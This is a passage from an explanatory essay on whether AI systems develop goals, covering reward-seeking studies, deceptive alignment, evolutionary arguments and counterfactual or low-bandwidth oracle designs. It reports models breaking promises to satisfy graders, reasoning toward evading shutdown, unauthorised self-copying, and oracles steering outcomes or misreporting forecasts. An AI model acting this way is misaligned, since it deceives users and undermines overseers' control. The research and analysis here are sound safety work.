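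Further training may make one of these characters more permanent. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026), a base model learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of what users see. Anthropic is confident that this account is an important part of the truth but less sure that it is complete. Later training might also give the model goals beyond producing plausible text. In the extreme version, which Anthropic calls the "masked shoggoth" after a monster from horror fiction, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to serve them.

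### Rewards for results

Reinforcement learning differs from prediction in what it scores. A predictor learns from a fixed text x₁, x₂, … and training minimises

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_(t−1))

Nothing the model outputs can change the text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer y, a grader gives it a reward R(y), and training maximises the average reward:

J = E_(y∼p)[ R(y) ]

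Suppose a model learns from records of programmers repairing faulty software. One in ten of them ran the tests before attempting a repair, and these programmers succeeded 90% of the time. The rest succeeded 50% of the time. A perfect predictor therefore assigns a 10% probability to running the tests first. Even if someone asks it to continue the record of a *successful* repair, the probability rises only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%.

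Now suppose that a company rewards the model for working software. If it runs the tests with probability p, it succeeds with probability 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p), which equals 0.5 + 0.4p. This is highest when p is 1, so the reward pushes the model towards running the tests every time. The model now tends to take a step because of what the step leads to, which is the kind of signal that can produce a desire-like state. Pure prediction doesn't supply it as long as the data really are fixed. (Forecasts that influence the events used to score them are another matter.)

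Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a base model can already do, and the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the question unresolved. Some think rewards only make the model select more reliably among answers it could already have given, while others think long training on unfamiliar problems leads to new kinds of solution. In support of the first view, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a base model predicts the reasoning of its reward-trained successor about as well as its own, because the training changed a small number of critical words and few of the others.

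This dispute matters less for the question of goals than it might seem. In the software example, rewards increase how often the model runs the tests from 10% to 100% without adding a new behavior. In the same way, a base model that occasionally writes like a determined person could become one that almost always does.

There is now direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue its grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The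 other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they implied that it rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The researchers also tested beliefs about trivial coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership rose over the run. Their behaviour changed little when the conflict did not involve the grader. The researchers also compared another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that had already learned in training to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's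 behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

This experiment comes close to the earlier test for steering, which distinguished a thermometer from a program that wants the building cleared. The task stayed the same, but the model's behaviour changed when its beliefs about the consequences changed. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not explain this, because the habit would have persisted despite the change in belief. Zhou and Ackerman, by contrast, found that models made no extra effort for outcomes they claimed to prefer. Approval seems to have influenced the late o3 version much more than stated preferences influenced those models, though the models and tasks were different.

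As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break promises much less often than before, perhaps because they made honesty more salient. The grader-following trend was also stronger in some coding tests than in others. But the general pattern does not depend on what the models write about themselves. Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

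But rewards don't promote every kind of goal. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 stages of training. At each stage they gave it the same 76 prompts and used another model to judge whether its answers included reasoning in favour of actions such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding bad behaviour. The share of answers that did was 25.0% after training on example answers and 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. During reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, it reached 46.1% but fell to 11.8% by the end.

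The peak may be partly due to chance, since it was only six prompts above the rate at the start of reinforcement learning, and a second judge agreed with the first on 55% of the answers at that point. The fall is more convincing, because the two judges agreed on 88% of the final answers and the rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end of reinforcement learning. Alparslan and colleagues warn that their test covers only what the model writes.

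The two studies are compatible. A model that solves mathematics problems gets no extra reward for resisting shutdown, so the reward does not encourage resistance. But the model is always rewarded for satisfying the grader. On this evidence, reinforcement learning tends to favour whatever goals help with the training tasks, and it will favour a general goal of seeking power only if power helps with those tasks.

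### A search inside the network

Training might also produce a network that runs its own search, comparing options by some internal standard and picking the best. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. They worried that its internal standard might match what the developers wanted during training but differ from it in other situations. At the time, this was largely theoretical.

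Varied training favours an inner search. Jebari and Lundborg discuss a game described by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a program earns points by rescuing sheep and loses its character if a wolf catches it. Tegmark thinks that the program acquires a desire to stay alive. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has only learned which sequence of moves scores best and would not avoid a different predator. Their reply is plausible if the program always plays in the same maze. If every game had a new maze and new predators, no fixed sequence would work, and a network that looked ahead and avoided whatever could kill it would score better.

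Good behaviour in training doesn't reveal which goal, if any, a network has learned. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case in which a program rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. Running to the right may be just a habit, so the case isn't clear evidence of an inner search, but it shows how training can produce the wrong target.

Training a network to predict fixed data can also favour an internal search, because people's writing contains the results of their own searches. To predict a grandmaster's next move, the network may have to search for good moves. But it has to predict the move the grandmaster would play, even if it finds a better one, and in a game between beginners it has to predict the blunders. Training gives no extra reward for searching for outputs that would change the world, because no output can alter a text that already exists.

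A goal that earns no extra reward in training is not necessarily penalised. A network that wanted something else, and predicted accurately only so that training would leave it unchanged, would get the same score as an honest predictor. Hubinger and colleagues called this *deceptive alignment*. Scheming would not help the network predict, and it would use up capacity that could have improved its forecasts. That is some reason to expect training not to produce such a network, but the score alone doesn't rule it out. Showing that such networks are rare enough to ignore would take a separate argument.

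### Dogs and wolves

Some people expect AI to acquire goals the way animals did. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and that competition between developers could make selection a dominant force in AI. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that their differences affect survival and reproduction, and that offspring resemble their parents. AI systems vary, companies copy the successful ones, and new models inherit features from old ones.

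In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dogs meet the same three conditions. They argue that what matters is who controls reproduction. Wolves that survive in the wild leave offspring, whereas breeders decide which dogs do, and they have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. AI is so far domesticated in this sense, since people decide which systems to develop, copy and release, as they did with GPT-4 and GPT-5.

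*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that AI has become the opposite of selfish. People select it for usefulness, so it tends to please its users slavishly. The danger is that it will confirm their unrealistic beliefs.

Boudry and Friederich are more cautious, noting that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since breeders have also produced vicious fighting dogs and an army could breed AI for lethality. They also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and pretends to be docile. They reply that an AI would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them, so deception can't explain where the motives came from. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but the motives could still have other origins, such as imitation or rewards. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set aside the separate argument from *instrumental convergence*, that self-preservation and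 resources are useful for almost any goal. That argument assumes the system already has a goal, so it doesn't apply to a predictor without one.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with animal breeding less reassuring. Animal breeders mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect their control over the animals. AI developers select for intelligence, which makes an AI better able to deceive people and escape, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026). Imperfect control also selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and testing may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

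In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry concedes that last point but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. He thinks his critics confuse two meanings of "goal", the persistent drives of evolved creatures and the narrow targets that people program into machines. In his view, a language model that seems to deceive is only imitating deceptive people, because its future doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. When a reader suggested that a superintelligent AI would have a ranking of world states, Boudry answered that such a ranking has to be "programmed directly, or bred through selection".

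Reinforcement learning is a form of selective breeding. It acts on the numbers inside one network rather than on a population of animals, and it keeps the changes that earn more reward. A deception that succeeds during training can therefore affect what the network becomes. Boudry is right that this stops once the company stops training the model, but tendencies produced by training can remain, just as a retriever bred for hunting will fetch sticks for a family that doesn't hunt.

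The comparison with dogs does suggest that a wolf-like drive to survive and dominate is unlikely to arise by default. Both sides also agree that self-copying AI would be dangerous, because people would no longer control which systems reproduce. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But breeders get the traits they select for, which may not be the traits they want. The developers of o3 rewarded it for finishing tasks, and the late version of the model would break a promise in order to finish one.

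Training a predictor only on old text selects for accuracy, which doesn't require the predictor to obey instructions or pursue goals. But a developer could accidentally select for effects on the world as well. If a company trains twenty such predictors and keeps the one whose forecasts made its clients the most money, it has selected partly for those effects. A single choice among twenty is still a far weaker selection pressure than millions of rewarded attempts.

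## Can an oracle steer the world through its answers alone?

Selecting a predictor purely for accuracy can still favour forecasts that influence the world, if people act on them. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will collapse, savers may rush to withdraw their money, which could cause the collapse. A system that chose such a forecast in order to be right would be steering events just by answering a question.

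### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. The word comes from the philosophy of language. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does something instead of describing something. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a lender judges that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions defeat themselves. If an app predicts a traffic jam on the ring road, drivers may avoid the road and prevent the jam.

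Long before machine learning, social scientists debated whether a public prediction can be correct if people react to it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) notes that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered by proving that a public prediction can still be correct after people have reacted to it.

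Write p for the probability that a forecaster announces, and f(p) for the event's real probability once people have heard p. A forecast is *self-consistent* if

f(p) = p

For a single yes-or-no event, such a forecast usually exists. The gap f(p) − p cannot be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 1, so if f has no sudden jumps, the gap must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. With a jump, there may be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose announced chance of failing is above 50%. A rescue cuts the real chance to 10%, and without one it is 90%, so no announcement can be correct.

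The 1954 proofs settled whether a correct public forecast can exist. For oracle safety, the bigger worry is that several can exist at once.

### A run on a bank

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run this month, with so many savers withdrawing money at once that the bank fails. Forecasts of up to 40% leave savers calm, and the real chance of a run is then 20%. Forecasts of 70% or more cause a panic, and the chance is then 95%. Between those figures the chance rises in a straight line:

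f(p) = 0.2 + 2.5(p − 0.4)

Three forecasts are self-consistent. Announcing 0.2 leaves the chance at 0.2, and announcing 0.95 raises it to 0.95. The third, about 0.53, is on the sloping line and solves p = 0.2 + 2.5(p − 0.4).

Now suppose the newspaper's forecasting system earns the *log score*, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever then happened. (Language models have the same score, with the sign reversed, in their initial training.) The expected score for announcing p is

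S(p) = f(p) ln p + (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p)

All the scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The expected score is about −0.50 for announcing 0.2, −0.69 for 0.53 and −0.20 for 0.95. Announcing 0.95 gives the best expected score of any announcement, so a system that chooses its announcement to be as accurate as possible announces 0.95 and causes the run.

This forecast isn't a lie, and the system's track record would look excellent. If it announced a 95% chance of failure for each of a hundred such banks, about 95 would fail, and if it announced 20%, about 20 would. Both forecasts would be well calibrated, but the choice between them would decide the fate of about 75 banks. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes, in a more general setting, how to find predictors that shape outcomes yet make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from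 the real results. It also raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable.

The log score of a self-consistent forecast depends only on how close the forecast is to 0 or 1, so the system chooses the one that makes the outcome easiest to predict, whether or not that outcome is a disaster. If savers were calm enough that announcing a 2% chance of a run produced a 2% chance, that forecast would score −0.10. The system would then choose it over the forecast that ruined the bank, and so save the bank.

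### Different ways to arrive at 95%

Whether a system that announces 95% has steered anything depends on how it arrived at the number.

An oracle may have influence without choosing among the consistent answers. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and each month announces the previous month's observed failure rate as its forecast. If it starts at 60%, the next two figures are 70% and 95%, and the forecast stays at 95%. If it starts at 50%, the figures fall to 45%, 32.5% and then 20%. The starting figure determines which banks survive, but the system never compares the two futures. Changing the rewards confirms this. If calm savers left the chance of a run at 2%, a system that started at 60% would still end up at 95%, although announcing 2% would now score better. The system therefore has enormous influence without steering or having a desire-like state.

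Training may also reward the choice of forecast itself. Suppose engineers let the system announce forecasts, score them against what happens, and reinforce whatever produced good scores. This could produce a system that works out how readers would respond to each possible announcement and picks the one with the best expected score. Such a system is steering the world, and the internal ranking that drives its choices is a desire-like state. It pursues an outcome that closely matches its forecast, and the bank matters only as a means to that.

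But the same training could instead produce a system that has no information about readers and only a habit of announcing high numbers for shaky banks, because high numbers scored well. Training would then have selected the forecasts for their effects, but the system would have no desire-like state, like a rat that presses a lever out of habit. Engineers could distinguish the two systems by informing them that the newspaper won't publish this month's forecast. The system that works out readers' responses would switch to the chance of a run without a published forecast, whereas the one with the habit would still announce 95%. So this kind of training can produce harmful forecasts without producing a desire-like state. Varied training makes such a state more likely, though, because a fixed habit scores badly when some readers panic at 70% and others ignore the newspaper.

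Finally, the system could have a goal of its own, such as making the bank fail. It would then announce 95% even if 20% scored better. This is steering in the fullest sense, and it requires a desire-like state. It might also be hard to detect, since the system can serve its goal by choosing between two accurate forecasts. A system that wanted to protect the bank would also be steering people when it announced 20%, even if they were grateful.

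Heitzig thinks that the choice is the problem and the influence isn't, because people consult an oracle precisely in order to be moved by what they learn. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 come true, and announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 come true. An oracle that picks either is making a decision about the founder's world "on grounds the question never supplied". (Heitzig's remedy is to have the oracle report a set of probabilities by a fixed rule, which leaves it nothing to pick.)

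I think this is mostly right about steering.

 Influence without any choice can still ruin a bank, though, as the newspaper that starts at 60% shows.

### Why scoring for accuracy doesn't secure honesty

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they really believe. The log score is one example. This guarantee normally depends on the forecaster being unable to influence the predicted event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) dropped this assumption and found that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions.

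Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that the problem is very general. For the log score, one can see it by working out how the expected score changes as the announced probability rises slightly:

S′(p) = (f(p) − p) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) ln(p / (1 − p))

The first term rewards the oracle for moving its announcement towards the real probability, while the second rewards it for changing the real probability itself. In the second term, f′(p) is how strongly the real probability responds to a small change in the announcement, and the logarithm is positive for forecasts above 50% and negative for those below. If announcing a higher number makes the event more likely, this term pushes forecasts above 50% towards 100% and forecasts below 50% towards 0%.

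The first term is zero at a self-consistent forecast, so such a forecast can score best only if the second term is also zero. That happens when the forecast is exactly 50% or when a small change in it would not affect events. A small change in the newspaper's 95% forecast would not, because savers who have already panicked don't react to another percentage point. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the reaction curve is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is at the edge of the range. This holds for any strictly proper scoring rule that is smooth enough.

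Their own example of a bank run has a curved reaction:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the log score, 10% and 90% tie with an expected score of about −0.33. But a system that maximises its expected score will announce about 97%, which makes the real chance of a run about 94% and raises the expected score to −0.25. This forecast causes the run and also overstates its probability.

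Oesterheld and colleagues also measured the errors in simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, using a different proper rule, the quadratic score. In the 948 runs that finished, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities averaged 0.10. These were toy models with no real readers, so they show that large errors are possible but not how common they would be in practice.

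A better scoring rule helps only a little. For events with two outcomes, and a known limit on how strongly forecasts influence them, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to self-consistent as one likes. But the stakes then vary enormously with the forecast. A human expert might stand to gain or lose millions of dollars on forecasts near two-thirds and only a few cents on forecasts near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can get arbitrarily close to self-consistency. Even the rules that work for two outcomes still favour one self-consistent forecast over another, so an oracle can forecast accurately and still have an incentive to choose which future its forecast brings about.

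A system can also steer people's choices when they ask it about several options at once. Suppose a hospital manager asks for the chance that each of two new rotas will succeed, and will adopt whichever gets the higher number. Rota A would succeed 60% of the time and rota B only 5% of the time. If the system reports those figures honestly, the manager adopts A, and the expected log score is −0.67. If it reports 1% for A and 5% for B, the manager adopts B, and the expected score is better, at −0.20. The false figure for A is never discovered because A is never tried. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes this as a new type of performativity, because the predictor can influence which action people take by misreporting some of its predictions.

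### The Predict-O-Matic

A system that faces such an incentive doesn't necessarily respond to it. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, explores how one might. Predict-O-Matic is only supposed to make accurate predictions, but people rely on it so heavily that if it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. Its makers gave it no desire to move the market, but training it for accuracy could still reward it for doing so.

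Whether an oracle steers the world through its answers depends on how it is trained. If it learns only from old records, f′(p) in the formula for S′(p) is zero, so it gets no reward for influencing the outcome. If it keeps learning from events that follow its predictions, those predictions can affect the data it learns from.

Even then, gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves out the second term. It treats the outcome as given and computes which small change to the network would have predicted it better, so it follows only the first term, which pulls each forecast towards the truth. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of training can settle on a self-consistent forecast if events don't react too strongly to the forecasts, and that where it settles depends on where it started. An algorithm that tries out announcements and keeps whichever scores best follows both terms,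 because the effects of each announcement are part of its score. An engineer who thinks of both methods as "training for accuracy" could switch from one to the other without noticing that the incentive has changed.

A prediction might also improve a predictor's later scores by making other questions easier. One commenter in *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, an online discussion, objects that ordinary training would remove any tendency to predict with this aim. If part of the network gives a worse answer now to make later questions easier, training weakens that part for the error, and the later success doesn't strengthen it in particular. This is a good argument about gradient descent, but it doesn't cover every way of building a predictor. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that a model might search over possible predictions and compare their expected scores, either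 because engineers designed it to or because it learned to. Developers might also create powerful models by some process other than gradient updates.

An oracle can change the world even if it isn't rewarded for steering it. Suppose a film studio's machine labels each new film a hit or a flop, and the studio sets its advertising accordingly. Films labelled flops always flop, while films labelled hits succeed 99% of the time. The number of films the machine labels hits each season equals the number that succeeded the season before. The share of hits therefore shrinks by 1% a season, so a studio that starts with 50% hits has about 18% after a hundred seasons. Just by updating its predictions to match past results, the machine slowly moves the studio towards flops, the one outcome it can predict perfectly.

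### Experiments on small learners

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods make learners respond to this kind of incentive. They call an incentive *hidden* when a learner behaves as if it weren't there.

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the right prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness at the next step. This false prediction adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next prediction easier. Learners that used ordinary gradient descent almost never made it.

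The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often began to make the false prediction. Success was still measured by prediction error, but an outer process now compared whole learners, and those that had made their own future easier to predict scored better. Population-based training repeats the kind of selection made by the company that trains twenty forecasters and keeps one.

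In their second test, Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. The agent was set to maximize only its reward in the current round, so it should always defect. Simple learners did. Population-based training again produced many agents that cooperated. Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes did too, even without any outer process, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, which raises its current reward, and Q-learning wrongly credits that reward to cooperating now.

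The learners in these tests were tiny. In the basic version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's whole policy was a single adjustable number, which cannot contain a plan or represent the next round. So the experiments are fairly clean evidence that training can select behaviour for its effects on later data without creating a desire-like state in the learner.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news website, where a small network predicted which article each user would click. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner than the ordinary method did, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. It caused more change only among networks that were right more than 60% of the time, and below that level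 it caused less change than the ordinary method. The simulation shows that the choice of training method can speed up such changes even when the stated aim, predicting clicks, stays the same. It doesn't show that real websites work this way, because the designers built in the effects that articles had on users.

The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of a learner's manipulation went to the learners that replaced it. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but not on the simulated news website.

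### Language models

There seem to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 of whether language models choose among self-consistent forecasts. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the theory to "self-evolving" language models, whose outputs help shape their later training data. But it covers how to measure the uncertainty around the stable point that repeated training approaches, not whether a model picks its answers for their effects.

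Neither initial training on existing text nor later training on forecasting questions with settled answers rewards a model for making a forecast come true. A company would create that incentive if it rewarded a model when its live, published forecasts proved correct. Højmark and colleagues found that a late version of o3 acted on its beliefs about what the grader rewarded, which is a reason to expect that a capable model might respond to the incentive. However, their tasks involved coding and broken promises, not forecasts.

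A direct test would be fairly inexpensive to run. Researchers could describe a bank and its savers to a model, say whether the newspaper will print its forecast, and vary how savers react while keeping the bank's finances the same. If the model moved from 95% to 2% when the calm outcome became easier to predict, it would be choosing its forecast to improve its score. Researchers could also use Oesterheld and colleagues' curve and have the model choose between forecasts of 10% and 90%, which earn the same log score. If it reliably picked the one that made the bank more likely to survive, that preference would have to come from something other than accuracy.

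## Which oracle designs remove the incentive to steer?

Better scoring rules cannot fully remove an oracle's incentive to steer if it is scored on forecasts that people have read. Researchers have therefore proposed changing other parts of the setup, such as scoring only unread answers or limiting what the oracle may say. We can compare these designs on the newspaper's question about a bank run. As before, the chance of a run is 20% for printed forecasts of up to 40%, then rises steadily to 95% at a forecast of 70% and stays there for higher forecasts. Suppose also that in months without a forecast, savers rely on rumour and the chance of a run is 45%.

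### Scoring only unread answers

The best-known design is the *counterfactual oracle* of Armstrong and O'Rourke. Someone asks it about a quantity F that an instrument or a public record will later reveal. Here F is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. The oracle gives an answer, o, and a random draw decides what happens to it. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. Occasionally there is an *erasure event*, E, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automated judge stores it, waits to see what happens to the bank, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is therefore

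R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule.

Influencing readers earns nothing under this formula. If people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens to the bank. If the oracle does receive a score, nobody has read the answer, so the answer cannot have affected the savers:

P(run | E, o) = P(run | E)

Proper scoring rules work when the forecaster cannot influence the event, and this design restores that condition. The oracle does best by reporting how likely a run would be if no forecast appeared.

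So it answers 45%. In an erased month, that answer has an expected log score of −0.69, while the alarming 95%, which scored best when people read the forecasts, has −1.67. (The draw has to be unpredictable. An oracle that knew people were going to read its answer would expect zero for any answer and have no reason to give a good one.)

The drawback is that the printed answer is wrong. Once savers read 45%, the chance of a run falls to 32.5%. Printing 32.5% instead would also be wrong, because the chance would then fall to 20%.

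Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the same gap with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. After a published forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. But a company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 after the network published a forecast of 6. A self-consistent forecast, one that would still be correct after publication, would have been 10.5.

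Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads it is no longer in the situation it describes. This is a fair objection in the bank example, but for some questions people want to know what would happen if no answer were given. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. For example, a health ministry that asks how many people will catch measles next year wants to know how many would catch it if the ministry did nothing, so that it can act to prevent those cases.

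The design also restricts what people can ask, since the judge has to find out the right answer without anyone reading the oracle's answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the oracle's answer is erased. In 2019 an online announcement, *Contest*, offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to an oracle, which suggests that good ones weren't obvious.

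Scoring the oracle only on erased answers also gives it feedback slowly. If the newspaper asks about one bank a month and erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle receives a score about once every eight years. The newspaper can speed this up by asking about many banks at once and erasing all the answers together, which gives the oracle a score for each.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a closely related procedure for ordinary machine learning. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* addresses the problem that training data become less relevant as the world changes. Christiano would keep training the system on live cases, selected at random only after it has answered. An erased forecast is in effect a live case picked for training. The system cannot tell in advance which cases will be picked, so it cannot give good answers only in those.

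Erasing an answer achieves little if another forecast takes its place. Suppose that after an erasure, the editor asks another oracle the same question and prints its answer. The savers have read a forecast after all, so the original oracle's best answer is no longer 45%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again, but a newspaper can't stop its rivals from running oracles. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that unless such oracles erase their answers at the same times, they will learn from each other's effects. If a rival's front page regularly causes panics, the newspaper's oracle will learn to predict panics, even though its own erased answers never caused one.

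### The incentive and the ability to influence

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed oracles with *causal influence diagrams*, which show what incentives a training arrangement creates. The diagrams represent a system's decision, its reward and the relevant facts about the world as separate points, with arrows from causes to effects. A system can have an *incentive* to influence a fact if a chain of arrows leads from that fact to the reward, and the *ability* to influence it if a chain leads from the system's decision to that fact.

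An oracle that forecasts eclipses has an incentive in this sense but no ability. The moon's position affects its score, and nothing it writes affects the moon. The newspaper's original forecasting system had both, because its diagram contained the chain

answer → bank → reward

With a counterfactual oracle, the random draw determines where this chain breaks. If people read the answer, the oracle can influence the bank but has no incentive to, because the reward is always zero and so no arrow leads from the bank to the reward. If the system erases the answer, no arrow leads from the answer to the bank, so the oracle can't act on its incentive.

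*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) puts both cases into one diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual world but never see it in the counterfactual one, and the reward depends only on the counterfactual world. No arrow runs from the bank in the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make that bank fail.

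The method is better at ruling out incentives than at establishing them. If no chain leads from the bank to the reward, a system that maximises its reward gains nothing by influencing the bank. If there is a chain, the theorem shows only that some choice of numbers would create an incentive.

Ruling out an incentive also depends on including every causal arrow in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves can make the video game *Super Mario* run arbitrary code, a route its designers presumably didn't foresee. For a counterfactual oracle, the worrying route is through the automated judge, which has to process even the erased answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nothing can manipulate the judge.

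The diagrams also describe a trained system as if it were maximising its reward. In the paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues call the system's utility "a kind of fiction", because a system whose training has ended may never receive a reward again. Like Dennett, they think the description is justified if it predicts what the system does. A diagram can therefore show which behaviour the reward favours, but not whether training has produced a system that wants something else.

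### Erasing the answer only in a model

Holtman proposed a version of the counterfactual oracle that doesn't require real erasures. The oracle learns how the world works from its observations, then builds an altered model, the *planning world*, in which people who consult the oracle always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in the planning world and displays that answer in the real world.

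For the bank, this answer is again 45%, and printing it lowers the true figure to 32.5%, as before. But the newspaper never has to discard a forecast.

Holtman describes this oracle as an agent whose only actions are displaying answers, and it chooses the answer that scores highest. But by the test used for the thermometer, it doesn't steer its readers. If printed forecasts made savers twice as nervous but the chance of a run without a forecast stayed the same, the oracle would still answer 45%. It has something like a desire, but about an imaginary world where nobody reads its answers.

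It is hard to learn what happens when the screen is blank, because in reality it never is. Holtman suggests using occasions when people got an answer to some other question. A forecast of the wheat harvest, for example, gives savers as little information about the bank as a blank screen would. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't check the estimate directly. If the oracle wrongly estimates that the chance without a forecast is 60%, the newspaper prints 60% and the real chance rises to 70%. There is never a month without a forecast to expose the mistake. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures are wasteful, but they provide months without a forecast, against which the estimate can be checked.

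### A short list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but allows the oracle to choose only from a short list. The designers leave out anything that might help the oracle escape their control, for instance by setting a maximum length too short for a dangerous message. The reward depends on what happens after people have read the answer and acted on it. If the question is which company's shares will do best next week, and the list contains n companies, the reward could be

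R = (n − r) / (n − 1)

where r is the position in which the chosen company finishes. Naming the best performer earns 1, and naming the worst earns 0.

The reward can also depend on people's judgement. A foundation might ask the oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, then fund that project and another picked at random. The foundation would later judge both projects and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

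This design does not remove the incentive to steer. Suppose the newspaper's oracle can answer only "run" or "no run", and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Savers react to "run" as they would to a forecast of 95%, and to "no run" as they would to a forecast of 20%. "Run" is then right 95% of the time, and "no run" only 80% of the time. The oracle therefore answers "run", and the bank probably fails.

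Armstrong and O'Rourke are aware of the problem and recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything. The question about the bank isn't top answer preserving, because "no run" would be the better guess if the oracle stayed silent, with a 55% chance of being right, but "run" is better once people hear the answer.

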